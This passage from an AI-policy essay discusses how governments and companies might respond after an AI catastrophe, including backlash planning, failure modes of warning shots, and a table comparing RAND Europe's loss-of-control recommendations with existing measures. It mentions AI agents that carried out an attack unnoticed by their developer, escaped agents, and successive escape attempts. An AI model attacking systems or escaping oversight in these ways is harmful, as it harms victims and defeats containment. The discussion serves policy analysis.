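### Planning for the day after

Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely trigger was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it held exercises on a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

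The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in November's midterm elections and would then move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster. They expected such an attempt to run into trouble for three reasons. Many members of Congress know little about AI. The economy has come to depend on data-centre construction, so slowing construction could hurt the economy. And people have already downloaded powerful open-weight models, which no American law can recall. The companies expected Democrats to be divided even if they controlled both houses.

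Some Democratic proposals would ban superintelligence or pause advanced development. A compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI had support from both parties and some of the industry, but experts doubted that anyone could switch off every AI system. The players in Washington spent months on that task.

The companies' main preparation was to educate members of Congress. According to Axios, executives believed that no regulation could pass at the time but wanted to shape the bills that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. In Kingdon's terms, they were filling the policy stream. Kefauver also had a proposal ready before thalidomide, and there is nothing improper in that. But the public may want something different from what the companies will offer. *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*, published by Common Dreams, reports a June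 survey in which nearly 80 per cent of Americans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. When the only options were banning AI outright or leaving it unregulated, 63 per cent chose the ban, which is a sign of strong feeling but doesn't mean that 63 per cent want a ban.

In response to the Axios report, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said it shouldn't take a catastrophe for Washington to regulate. When AI companies published a letter asking the government for urgent action, a critic quoted in Common Dreams replied that a threat that serious also warranted binding rules and independent oversight.

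One Democratic aide told Axios that the parties could cooperate in a real crisis, as they had in 2008 and during COVID-19. The pandemic is a less comforting precedent than the aide seems to think, because Congress cooperated on relief. After an AI disaster, it might likewise compensate victims and pay for repairs without restricting the training of new models.

### How a response can fail

A response may take too long. One reader told Soares that campaigners for major reforms in the United States often plan on six to ten years. The 1962 drug law passed within months of the scandal only because the bill already existed. If AI insiders are right to expect a major event within a year, a campaign that begins after the event could still be under way several model generations later. A very severe disaster might slow governments more than it slowed AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points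 out that a pandemic could leave officials struggling to cope with the sick while developers carried on much as before.

A government may also act against the wrong target. Terrorists based mostly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September, but the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq in response. If Anyone Builds It uses this example to warn about misdirected anger, but also to show that people with a plan ready can use a loosely related shock to carry it out. A minor disaster caused by a crude AI could therefore, in principle, lead to a ban on superintelligence. The more likely mistake is to blame only the people who used the AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a virus, AI companies could say that the danger was bad users and that they needed to build better defences faster. If a hostile state used AI to attack power stations, the public would blame the state.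 RAND's players, who had to decide whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, showed how easily officials could get this wrong even when trying hard.

The shock could instead speed up the race. The American public took Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, seriously when the Soviet Union launched it in 1957, though an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch." *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* calls Sputnik the warning shot that set off the space race, because it persuaded politicians to spend heavily on American research. A frightening display of AI by China could have the same effect, and so could a successful American military use of AI. After a cyberattack, people would naturally demand AI that can defend networks. Anthropic has argued that the same abilities that make its model useful to attackers make it crucial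 for defence. That may well be true, as the defenders' dilemma suggests, but it is also a reason to keep building AI under almost any circumstances.

The last danger is that people get used to warnings. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight things a warning needs to work. It has to be likely, timely, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development in response, and they need a plan ready. Cyberattacks are the most probable kind of warning, but they surprise people less because people have expected them for years. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it led to queues at petrol stations and the White House got involved.

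By these criteria, the Hugging Face incident was sudden and clearly the work of AI, but it wasn't vivid, because almost nobody's daily life changed. If each incident is 50% worse than the last, none will look like a break with the past, but the tenth after the first will be about 58 times as bad as the first (1.5¹⁰). *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that escape attempts will go this way, with each slightly more competent attempt treated as old news until one succeeds.

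This is in tension with the research that found policy windows opening after repeated events. Repeated events can have either effect, probably depending on whether anyone connects them. After three reports of escaped agents, an employee may respond to a fourth by signing a letter, while a newspaper reader may skip the story.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies also can't learn from accidents the way engineers did after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967. Those engineers traced the probable causes to details such as worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, and fixed them. According to the book, nobody can yet take a model apart and find the equivalent of the worn wiring, so companies retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. The contrast is a little too sharp, since OpenAI did identify impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages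 between agents as causes of the July attack. But those are the circumstances in which the agents misbehaved. Knowing them helps to prevent the same accident, but is much less useful for predicting what the model would do in the next unfamiliar situation.

### What governments and companies have prepared

A year before the break-in at Hugging Face, Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe recommended measures for this kind of emergency, some of which now exist. They found that governments and developers had no shared way of recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed.

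| Recommendation | What exists |
|---|---|
| A shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it | Several rival definitions, and one published set of warning levels that nobody has to use |
| Reliable, standard tests for dangerous abilities | Tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's for self-copying, which don't show what would happen outside the laboratory |
| Clear rules for escalating an alarm, and regular practice | Exercises at OpenAI, which nonetheless let a test continue after an alert in June |
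| Compulsory reporting of incidents | Laws in the EU and California, with New York to follow in January 2027 |
| Protection for employees who speak out | A law in California |
| Coordination between countries | A new channel between the United States and China |
| Fast, flexible containment | Uneven. The UK institute isolated a test within an hour of noticing a problem, while OpenAI took more than a week to trace an attack to its own agents |

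Somani and colleagues also want governments to track computing resources and strengthen the security of model weights. These measures would make it harder for an AI to leave its developer or to find hardware afterwards.

The reporting laws are the most solid progress in the table, but they work only once a company knows what has happened. In July, OpenAI didn't know its own agents were carrying out an attack, so it couldn't report it, and Hugging Face couldn't name the attacker. To close that gap, a regulator would need to receive the victim's report and the developer's unexplained alerts at the same time, and have someone assigned to compare them.
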